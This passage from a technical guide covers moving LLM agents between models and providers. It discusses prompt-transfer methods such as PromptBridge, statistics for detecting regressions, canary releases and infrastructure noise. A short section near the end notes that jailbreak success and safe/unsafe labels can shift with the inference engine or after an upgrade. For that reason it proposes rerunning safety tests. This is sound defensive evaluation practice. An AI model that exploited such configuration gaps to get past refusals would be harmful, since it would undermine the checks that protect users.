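| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.9% | 77.5% | – |

The software roughly matched the experts, but neither improved results much. The team reports that it cut the human work from about 60 days per model to 2. The paper's headline gains of 2 to 3 points come from prompts that also included product images, so they reflect extra information as well as better wording. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, adaptation added 0.6 points while the cost per request rose from 5.1 to 16.2 cents, which would be worthwhile only if errors are expensive.

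The team concludes that the meaning of a prompt transfers reliably. That may be true of a catalogue task with explicit definitions, but it's a less safe assumption for an agent. The most dangerous line in the refund prompt was "For damaged items, check the payment history", and the fault was in its meaning. A search that isn't allowed to change the meaning would preserve that fault on every new model.

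### Translating prompts with PromptBridge

A company with hundreds of prompts may not want to run a search for each one. Wang and colleagues' PromptBridge instead tries to learn how prompts for one model differ from prompts for another, and to reuse that lesson. It works in four steps:

1. Take a set of calibration tasks. Wang and colleagues used 54 programming tasks with 20 questions each.
2. For each task, search for a good prompt for the old model and a good prompt for the new one.
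3. Show the pairs to a strong model, GPT-5 in their tests, and ask it to summarise how the prompts for the two models differ.
4. Give GPT-5 the summary and an old prompt for a task outside the calibration set, and ask for a version that suits the new model.

The last step needs no examples from the new task. The summary in the third step is important. When Wang and colleagues skipped it and showed GPT-5 the best single pair as an example, Llama-3.1-70B's score on HumanEval fell to 41%, below the 69% it scored with the unchanged prompt.

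They also tried a much simpler method, giving GPT-5 the old prompt and the new model's name and asking for a better version. The table shows average scores over five programming benchmarks when the old prompt was GPT-4o's.

| New model | Prompt unchanged | Rewritten once by GPT-5 | PromptBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5% | 62.7% | 69.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.1% | 67.8% | 70.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.2% | 40.6% | 42.6% |
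| Qwen3-32B | 37.6% | 38.9% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.5% | 30.2% | 29.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.1% | 44.8% | 45.0% |

PromptBridge gained 4.5 points on average, compared with 2.3 for the single rewrite, which needed only one call. The single rewrite was less reliable, and it lowered o3's score on hard competition problems from 49% to 32%.

The most impressive result is on SWE-bench Verified. With a prompt tuned for o4-mini, o3 resolved 33.4% of the issues, hardly more than the 32.0% it resolved with the default prompt. With PromptBridge's version, it resolved 46.0%. Wang and colleagues report this as a relative gain of 27.39%, but they seem to have divided the 12.6-point increase by the new score instead of the old one. Dividing by the old score gives 37.7%. The increase is well beyond the differences of 2 to 6 points that Bjarnason and colleagues saw between identical runs, but Llama-3.1-70B's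 rise from 7.6% to 8.8% is smaller than those differences.

On Terminal-Bench, which has 80 tasks, the paper reports a relative gain of 39.44% for o3 but shows the underlying scores only in a chart. It does report that o3 scored 36.25% with the default prompt and no higher with the transferred one. If the percentage follows the paper's stated formula, the gain is at most about 14 points, or 11 tasks.

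PromptBridge's gains may not come from fitting the prompt to the model. Its prompt for o3 contains instructions to use the exact function name, return only code, handle empty inputs and choose an efficient algorithm, which is sound advice for almost any model. On o4-mini, its prompts also scored higher on average than prompts found by searching on o4-mini itself (70.7% against 68.0%). Running the adapted prompts on the old model, GPT-4o, would help to settle this. If GPT-4o improved just as much, that would suggest PromptBridge is a good way to improve prompts in general.

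PromptBridge did little for agents working in a team. In the four-agent programming system from the previous section, Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama-3.1-70B in the planning role only. The system scored 92.07% on HumanEval with the original planning prompt and 87.20% with the adapted one, a loss of eight problems. A likely reason is that the other agents' prompts were still written for plans in the old style. With Llama in all four roles, adapting all four prompts made almost no difference.

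A related method, in *Don't Start Over* (2026), trains a small network to translate "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers instead of words. It requires direct access to the models, so it does not work through an ordinary API.

The methods have very different requirements. In the table, a run is one attempt at a task and may take several model calls.

| Method | Labelled examples | Use of models |
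|---|---|---|
| Revision by hand | Enough to test each draft | One pass through the tests per draft |
| One rewrite by a strong model | None | One call |
| Amazon's framework | 10 during the search, plus a large separate set | Up to 60 versions; most searches settle within 13 |
| TRAS | 60–150 | 2,825–9,049 calls |
| MIPROv2, heaviest setting | 90–450 | 2,270–6,926 runs |
| GEPA | 90–450 | 1,839–7,051 runs |
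| PromptBridge | 1,080 for calibration, none for a new prompt | Up to 4,000 rewrites per calibration task and model, then one call per prompt |

These searches are affordable for short questions and a small model. GEPA's searches on all six tasks cost Agrawal and colleagues $86 with GPT-4.1 Mini. But if one attempt by a coding agent costs $1, a search with as many attempts would cost about $2,000 to $7,000 per task. PromptBridge makes sense only for a company that will reuse the calibration many times before either model is retired. Casey and colleagues say their models are retired about once a year.

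### One shared prompt or one per model

A shop with five prompts and four models can use the same five prompts for every model or maintain a separate version for each model, which makes twenty. With twenty, every change in refund policy requires up to four edits, and if someone misses one, customers will get different decisions depending on which model handles their case.

Separate prompts are worth this trouble when models need contradictory instructions. For example, capital letters may have helped slightly on Nova 2 Lite, but Anthropic warns that emphatic wording can make some Claude models call tools too often. Anthropic also uses more than one prompt. According to Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, Claude Code's prompt for Opus shrank from 2,686 words to 830, or 514 with memory turned off, while Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still get 2,094 words with every rule intact. Small models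 may also gain more from prompts of their own. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) used prompts to make creative writing more varied. Prompts found using two other models gave Qwen3-1.7B only about two-thirds of the benefit of prompts found using Qwen3-1.7B itself.

However, tuning a separate prompt for each model creates more chances to overfit. A search picks the version that scores best on a fixed set of cases, so some of its edits will suit only those cases. An edit that helps on three models is less likely to be an accident than one that helps on a single model. Verint's experience also supports sharing one prompt across models. Its prompt for Claude 3 Haiku worked well on most of the newer models. The main fix was for Qwen3-32B, which produced the required XML reliably once the prompt included examples of it.

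The best compromise for most agents is probably a shared core with a short supplement for each model. The core holds the policy and the output format, and the supplement holds corrections such as "issue it without asking for confirmation". This resembles Amazon's division, except that developers must be willing to revise the core when a new model exposes a gap in it.

Old rules are the hardest part of a prompt to adapt, because often nobody remembers why they are there. A line such as "never refund to a different card" might be a fraud control, or a patch for a mistake that only a 2023 model made. Product Compass recommends keeping constraints, putting dates on adjustments made for a particular model, and deleting instructions that only supported weaker models. To do this, the shop needs a note beside each rule with its reason, the model it was written for and a case that shows the problem.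 The shop should keep any rule without such a note until its tests include the kind of case the rule covers.

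## Re-evaluating after a change

When a setting, provider, version or model changes, a team can find many of the resulting problems by testing its agent again. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks: record what changed, confirm that the interface still works, run the test cases several times, and only then try the new configuration on a few real customers. A single run of a few hundred cases detects only large changes.

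### Recording and pinning the configuration

A team can't explain a change in score unless it knows everything that changed, so it needs a full record of every test run. For the refund agent, the record might look like this (the values are invented):

```
run:       2026-12-01 14:00 UTC, 200 cases (set 7), grader 2
provider:  Provider A, through a router that may not switch
model:     requested gemma-4-31b, returned gemma-4-31b
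engine:    not disclosed
sampling:  temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, top-k 64
limits:    4,000 output tokens, 30 tool calls, 10-minute timeout
prompt:    refund prompt 12, saved exactly as sent
tools:     lookup_order 3, issue_refund 5
```

Vincent Schmalbach recommends storing the model name in the response as well as the one in the request, because a difference can show that the provider has pointed the name at another version. Saving the raw output separately from the parsed output shows whether the model or the parser caused a fault.

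Pinning means requesting one fixed version of a model, often a dated snapshot such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. A name without a date doesn't always refer to a fixed version. From Claude 4.6 onwards, Anthropic uses each dateless name for a single snapshot and says it doesn't update the snapshot's weights or configuration. For some older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, the dateless name points to the latest dated snapshot.

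Pinning a model version doesn't stop the provider from retiring it. OpenAI plans to shut down `gpt-5-2025-08-07` on 11 December 2026, 16 months after the date in its name. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and may give only about two weeks for previews. But it lists just three months' notice for GPT-4.1, the model to which Tursio moved its prompts. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations* and warns that cloud platforms may have different retirement dates. OpenAI's API can return a model's shutdown date, so a program can check for one daily. A team that runs open weights on its own machines can keep a version for as long as it likes.

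The provider can also change how it serves a pinned model, as Anthropic's 2025 bugs showed. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) report that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect a silent change to the servers. Sampling could also explain the difference, since they used the web interface and ran each prompt only three to five times. A team should rerun a small set of cases on a schedule, even when it has changed nothing.

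### Checking the interface first

Interface faults are easy to find and can make every later score meaningless. The team sends a few hundred requests and counts the responses that don't parse, call tools that don't exist, give an unexpected finish reason or reach the output cap. Fifty requests are too few, because if 1% of responses are faulty, a sample of 50 will contain no faulty responses 61% of the time. A sample of 300 will contain none 5% of the time.

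Verma treats the truncation rate as the main diagnostic for an unexpectedly low score, and recommends reporting it along with the cap, the range of response lengths and the stopping conditions. Casey and colleagues checked the output format before comparing accuracy. This check eliminated both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which didn't follow the required XML schema consistently.

The check should also confirm that errors are visible. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines how open-source applications on GitHub moved away from retired models. In about 8% of the genuine migrations, the application had hidden the failure, for example by showing an apology or returning an empty result. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A team can test for this by requesting a model that doesn't exist and checking whether anyone gets an alert.

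A change of format can look like a loss of ability, as it did with GPT-4's backticks in 2023. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on IFBench, a test of instruction following. The newer model scored 3.9 points lower under strict scoring but only 0.04 points lower when the scoring tolerated small differences in format. The strict score matters more when an agent makes a refund call that code has to parse, and the tolerant score matters more when it writes a message for a customer to read.

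### How much a single run can detect

Suppose the refund agent passes about half of 200 hard test cases. If the team runs the old and new configurations once each and treats the runs as independent, the 95% interval on the difference between their scores is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx \pm 0.098$$

or about ±10 points. A fall from 50% to 42% could easily be chance.

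This calculation ignores the fact that both runs used the same cases. A case that is easy for one configuration is usually easy for the other, and comparing the results case by case removes this shared difficulty. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the variance of the average difference as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{s_x^2 + s_y^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)}{n}$$

where x and y are the two configurations' scores on a case, s² is the variance of each, and n is the number of cases. The more closely the scores move together, the larger the covariance and the narrower the interval. If 10% of the cases change outcome, in roughly equal numbers each way, the top of the fraction falls from 0.50 to 0.10. The interval is then ±1.96 × √(0.10/200), or about ±4.4 points.

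Pairing works only if both configurations are tested on the same case. Jarmak abandoned a paired comparison because one system received a transformed copy of the code and the other received the original, although both tasks had the same name. The shop would have to reset its order database between runs for the same reason.

McNemar's test applies pairing to results that are either pass or fail. It ignores the cases with the same result in both runs and checks whether the others split more unevenly than coin flips would. If b cases passed only before the change and c passed only after it, the difference is significant at the 5% level when

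$$\frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c} > 3.84$$

With 20 changed cases, a split of 15 to 5 gives a test statistic of 5.0, which is significant, and a split of 14 to 6 gives 3.2, which isn't. An exact calculation from coin-flip probabilities is safer for numbers this small, and here it leads to the same conclusions (p = 0.04 and p = 0.12).

### Why repeated runs are still necessary

McNemar's test assumes that the cases are independent. If the provider's service degrades during one of the runs, many cases may fail together, and the result will look like an effect of the change. Running each configuration several times, on different days, makes this less likely and also averages out random variation. If all the changed cases in the example were due to chance, five runs of each configuration would narrow the interval from ±4.4 points to about ±2.

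Jarmak describes a comparison in which one configuration led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, mainly because it was 0.300 ahead on a single task. After three runs of each configuration, the lead fell to 0.0035 and the difference on that task was zero.

Single runs also don't reliably show which cases have changed. Xu and Wu ran 900 questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same settings. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the change was statistically significant.

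| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average, in points | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA (expert knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Even the upgrades that raised the average made answers to some questions reliably worse. Xu and Wu then picked one of the 50 runs at random for each question and model. In these single runs, 175 answers went from right to wrong, including those from the direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to Sol, but only 87 were on questions where answers had reliably got worse. A developer who rewrote a prompt to fix every newly failing case would therefore be responding to random variation about half the time.

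Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models often gave inconsistent answers, so these rates would be lower on an easier test. They also tested the models one after another over two weeks, so changes in how the models were served may account for some of the differences. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found a similar pattern in open models. Most questions showed no reliable change between versions, and the net gain was the difference between larger gains and losses that mostly cancelled out.

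Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs of each configuration would give an 80% chance of detecting a real change on their 500 coding tasks, given typical noise. The last column extends their calculation to 200 similar tasks, where each run is noisier.

| Change to detect | Runs with 500 tasks | Runs with 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 4 |
| 2 points | 9 | 23 |
| 1 point | 36 | 89 |

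Few teams will run 200 cases 89 times. Jarmak advises deciding in advance how large a change would alter the decision, using at least three runs, and drawing no conclusion if the test can't detect a change of that size. That seems right to me as a default. A team that would accept a 2-point loss for a much cheaper model doesn't need to measure a loss that small.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

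The right measure depends on how many attempts the agent gets. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits a coding agent that can test its work and try again. Pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, suits an agent that has to treat every customer correctly. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability 0.9, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

A team can estimate both from repeated runs. If a task succeeds in c of m runs, then

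$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}} \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

where the brackets count the ways of choosing k runs. For a task with 8 successes in 10 runs, pass@2 is 1 − 1/45, or 98%, and pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. The score for the whole test is the average over all tasks.

Raising the average success rate to the power k can give a figure far below the true pass^k, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always handles 90% of cases and always fails the rest has a pass^8 of 90%, but this calculation gives 43%. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of tasks on one attempt and 15.5% on all five attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 0.5% on all five.

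### Trying the change on live traffic

Test cases can't cover everything customers write, so the last step is to test on real requests. The shop can first run the new configuration in shadow mode, where it receives copies of real messages but its refund calls are not executed. The shop can then use the new configuration for a small share of customers, which is often called a canary release, and keep the old one as a fallback.

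Both configurations should run at the same time, with customers assigned at random, because the mix of complaints in the week after a holiday differs from the mix the week before. Suppose the shop has 10,000 customers a day, sends 5% of them to the new configuration, and normally has to correct 2% of refunds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%, it would need about 2,400 customers on the new configuration, which would take about five days. Serious errors, such as paying the wrong person, should stop the trial at once.

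### Moving the refund agent to a local model

Suppose the shop wants to move its agent from a large open model at a hosting provider to a smaller model on its own machine, which runs llama.cpp. It changes one factor at a time so that it can trace any fall in the score to a particular change. At each stage, it runs 200 cases five times. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| Stage | Success | Invalid tool calls |
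|---|---|---|
| Large model at the hosting provider | 88% | 0.5% |
| Provider: same model on a rented server with vLLM | 87% | 0.5% |
| Engine: llama.cpp replaces vLLM | 78% | 11% |
| Same engine, parser corrected | 87% | 0.5% |
| Model: smaller model, old prompt | 75% | 2% |
| Prompt: adapted to the smaller model | 82% | 1% |

Because invalid calls rose, the shop can attribute the 9-point fall to the parser, which it can fix. Without the intermediate stages, it might have blamed the smaller model for that loss too. The final system scores 6 points below the original, and the shop can decide whether the savings justify that drop.

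The stages can overlap. The hosting provider may not disclose its engine, so moving to a rented server could change both the provider and the engine. The shop should also keep the weights at the same precision when it changes engines, or treat quantization as another stage. If the original model were Claude or GPT-6, the shop couldn't run it on its own server. It would first have to switch to a hosted copy of the new model, then change the provider and engine.

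Factors can also interact. Suppose the old prompt scores 87% on the large model and the adapted prompt scores 86%. On the small model, the adapted prompt scores 7 points higher than the old one. Switching from the large model to the small one then lowers the score by 12 points with the old prompt but only 4 with the adapted prompt, so the share of the fall that the shop attributes to the model depends on whether it changes the model or the prompt first. Engines and sampling settings interact too, because vLLM and llama.cpp apply temperature and truncation in different orders.

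Testing every combination of four factors with two options each would take 16 configurations. It is more practical to test the pairs with a known reason to interact, such as model and prompt, engine and sampling settings, or model and output cap.

### When the test machine changes the score

The computer an agent runs its commands on can also affect the result. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic tried six resource limits with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

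Under the strictest limit, the system shut down a task's container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With no limit, 0.5% failed for that reason, and the score was 6 points higher, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

Tripling the recommended resources cut infrastructure errors to 2.1% but barely changed the score, because the agent would have failed most of the crashed tasks anyway. Above that level, the extra resources let the agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python libraries, which uses up the memory in a small container. Others write the calculation from scratch and need much less memory. The memory limit can therefore change which model scores higher.

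The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points unless the test setups are documented and match. This is sensible, especially since identical runs can differ by that much. Anthropic tested the effect rigorously only on its own models, but a container that runs out of memory will stop any model's program.

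### When to repeat a safety test

A safety result applies to the configuration that was tested. Jailbreak success can vary between inference engines even with the same weights, so a test on one engine doesn't fully cover another. Vincent Schmalbach cites a study, DriftBench, in which 23.85% of labels switched between safe and unsafe after one production upgrade. That upgrade was especially disruptive, so the figure is closer to a worst case than a typical result.

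*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the provider, model version, prompt templates, retrieval ranking or main document collection changes. The tests look for weakened refusals, leaks of private data and new factual errors, not for identical text. An agent needs a longer list of triggers, because it can act:

| Change | Suggested safety test |
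|---|---|
| Model, version or precision | Full set |
| Provider, engine or chat template | Full set |
| System prompt, scaffold or safety filter | Full set |
| New tool or wider permissions | Full set, with new cases for the tool |
| Sampling settings or reasoning effort | A sample, then the full set if behaviour changes |
| Larger token budget | Full set, including tests of dangerous abilities |

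The token budget belongs on the list because a test with a small budget may miss what the deployed agent can do, as AISI's hacking challenges showed.

A test with no failures can also miss rare ones. If the refund agent makes no unsafe payment in 300 independent attempts, the team can rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. At 10,000 customers a day, a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 100 unsafe payments daily.

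### Cost, old tests and unreliable graders

Running 200 cases five times on two configurations takes 2,000 attempts. That is $100 if an attempt costs 5 cents and $2,000 if it costs $1. A team can save money by stopping when the interface check fails, and by reusing saved results for the old configuration. It should still rerun a sample of the old configuration to check that its results haven't shifted, which has to happen before the provider retires the model.

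Test sets go out of date. When Xu and Wu screened benchmarks, only 2 of 30 questions from MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, had a success rate between 10% and 90% on at least one of their three models. A test that every model passes can reveal a severe regression but not a small change. Cases can also become wrong. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, an old case may mark a correct refusal as a failure. The team should correct such cases, add failures from live traffic, and rerun the old configuration on the revised set before comparing scores.

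Automated graders can hide a decline. Casey and colleagues compared several with human judgements. On their internal test, the best grader accepted about 90.5% of right answers but also 37.5% of wrong ones. If an agent's true accuracy is a, such a grader reports

$$0.905a + 0.375(1 - a)$$

A fall in true accuracy from 90% to 80% would therefore be measured as a fall from 85.2% to 79.9%, about half its real size. The 37.5% acceptance rate for wrong answers is uncertain because the sample contained few of them, and the same grader accepted only about 10% of wrong answers on HotpotQA. Casey and colleagues allowed for both the grader's errors and this uncertainty when they compared models.

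If the grader is a language model, upgrading it can change the scores even when the agent stays the same. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that models used to grade search results lost some of their earlier abilities after upgrades and were least stable after major ones. A team should keep the grader fixed while it changes the agent, and regrade a set of saved answers when it has to replace the grader. The refund agent can avoid much of this problem because ordinary code can check in the database whether the right customer received the right amount.

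### How often teams test again

The available evidence suggests that systematic re-testing is uncommon. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports interviews with 20 teams whose agents were in use or close to it. Fifteen had no set of test tasks with expected results and relied on live comparisons, user feedback and monitoring. One team kept old models running beside new ones because upgrades could break its agents. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) found that practitioners want automated evaluation but still depend heavily on human judgement.

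Kim estimates that 82% of migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Reviewers classed 40% of these late migrations as repairs and 45% as planned changes with no reported breakage. Across the migrations studied, only 4.5% of the commit messages, the notes that developers attach to code changes, mentioned an evaluation or a regression suite, although 11% of the changes added some kind of check to the code. This is weak evidence about companies, because the sample consists of public projects and developers don't mention every test they run.

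Longer notice seems to help projects migrate on time. About 14% of migrations from OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice, came after the shutdown, compared with 79–98% of migrations from Claude models with 60 to 114 days' notice. Projects that had already been through one retirement were just as likely to be late for the next.

Less evidence exists about what re-testing catches. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes an automated check that ran 38 times over four weeks on one application and recommended a rollback twice. It stopped one version that didn't cite its sources properly. Chishti and colleagues ran 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models and found most of the problems in structured output. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in fields the prompt hadn't requested. Neither study measured how many failures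 would have reached users without the tests.

Chishti and colleagues propose a release gate that blocks an update unless it meets a set standard, such as always producing valid JSON, for each type of risk. They acknowledge choosing the thresholds by intuition. If a gate required all 25 prompts to succeed, an agent with a 99% success rate on each prompt would fail it 22% of the time, so a failure is better treated as a reason to run more tests than as proof that the update is worse.
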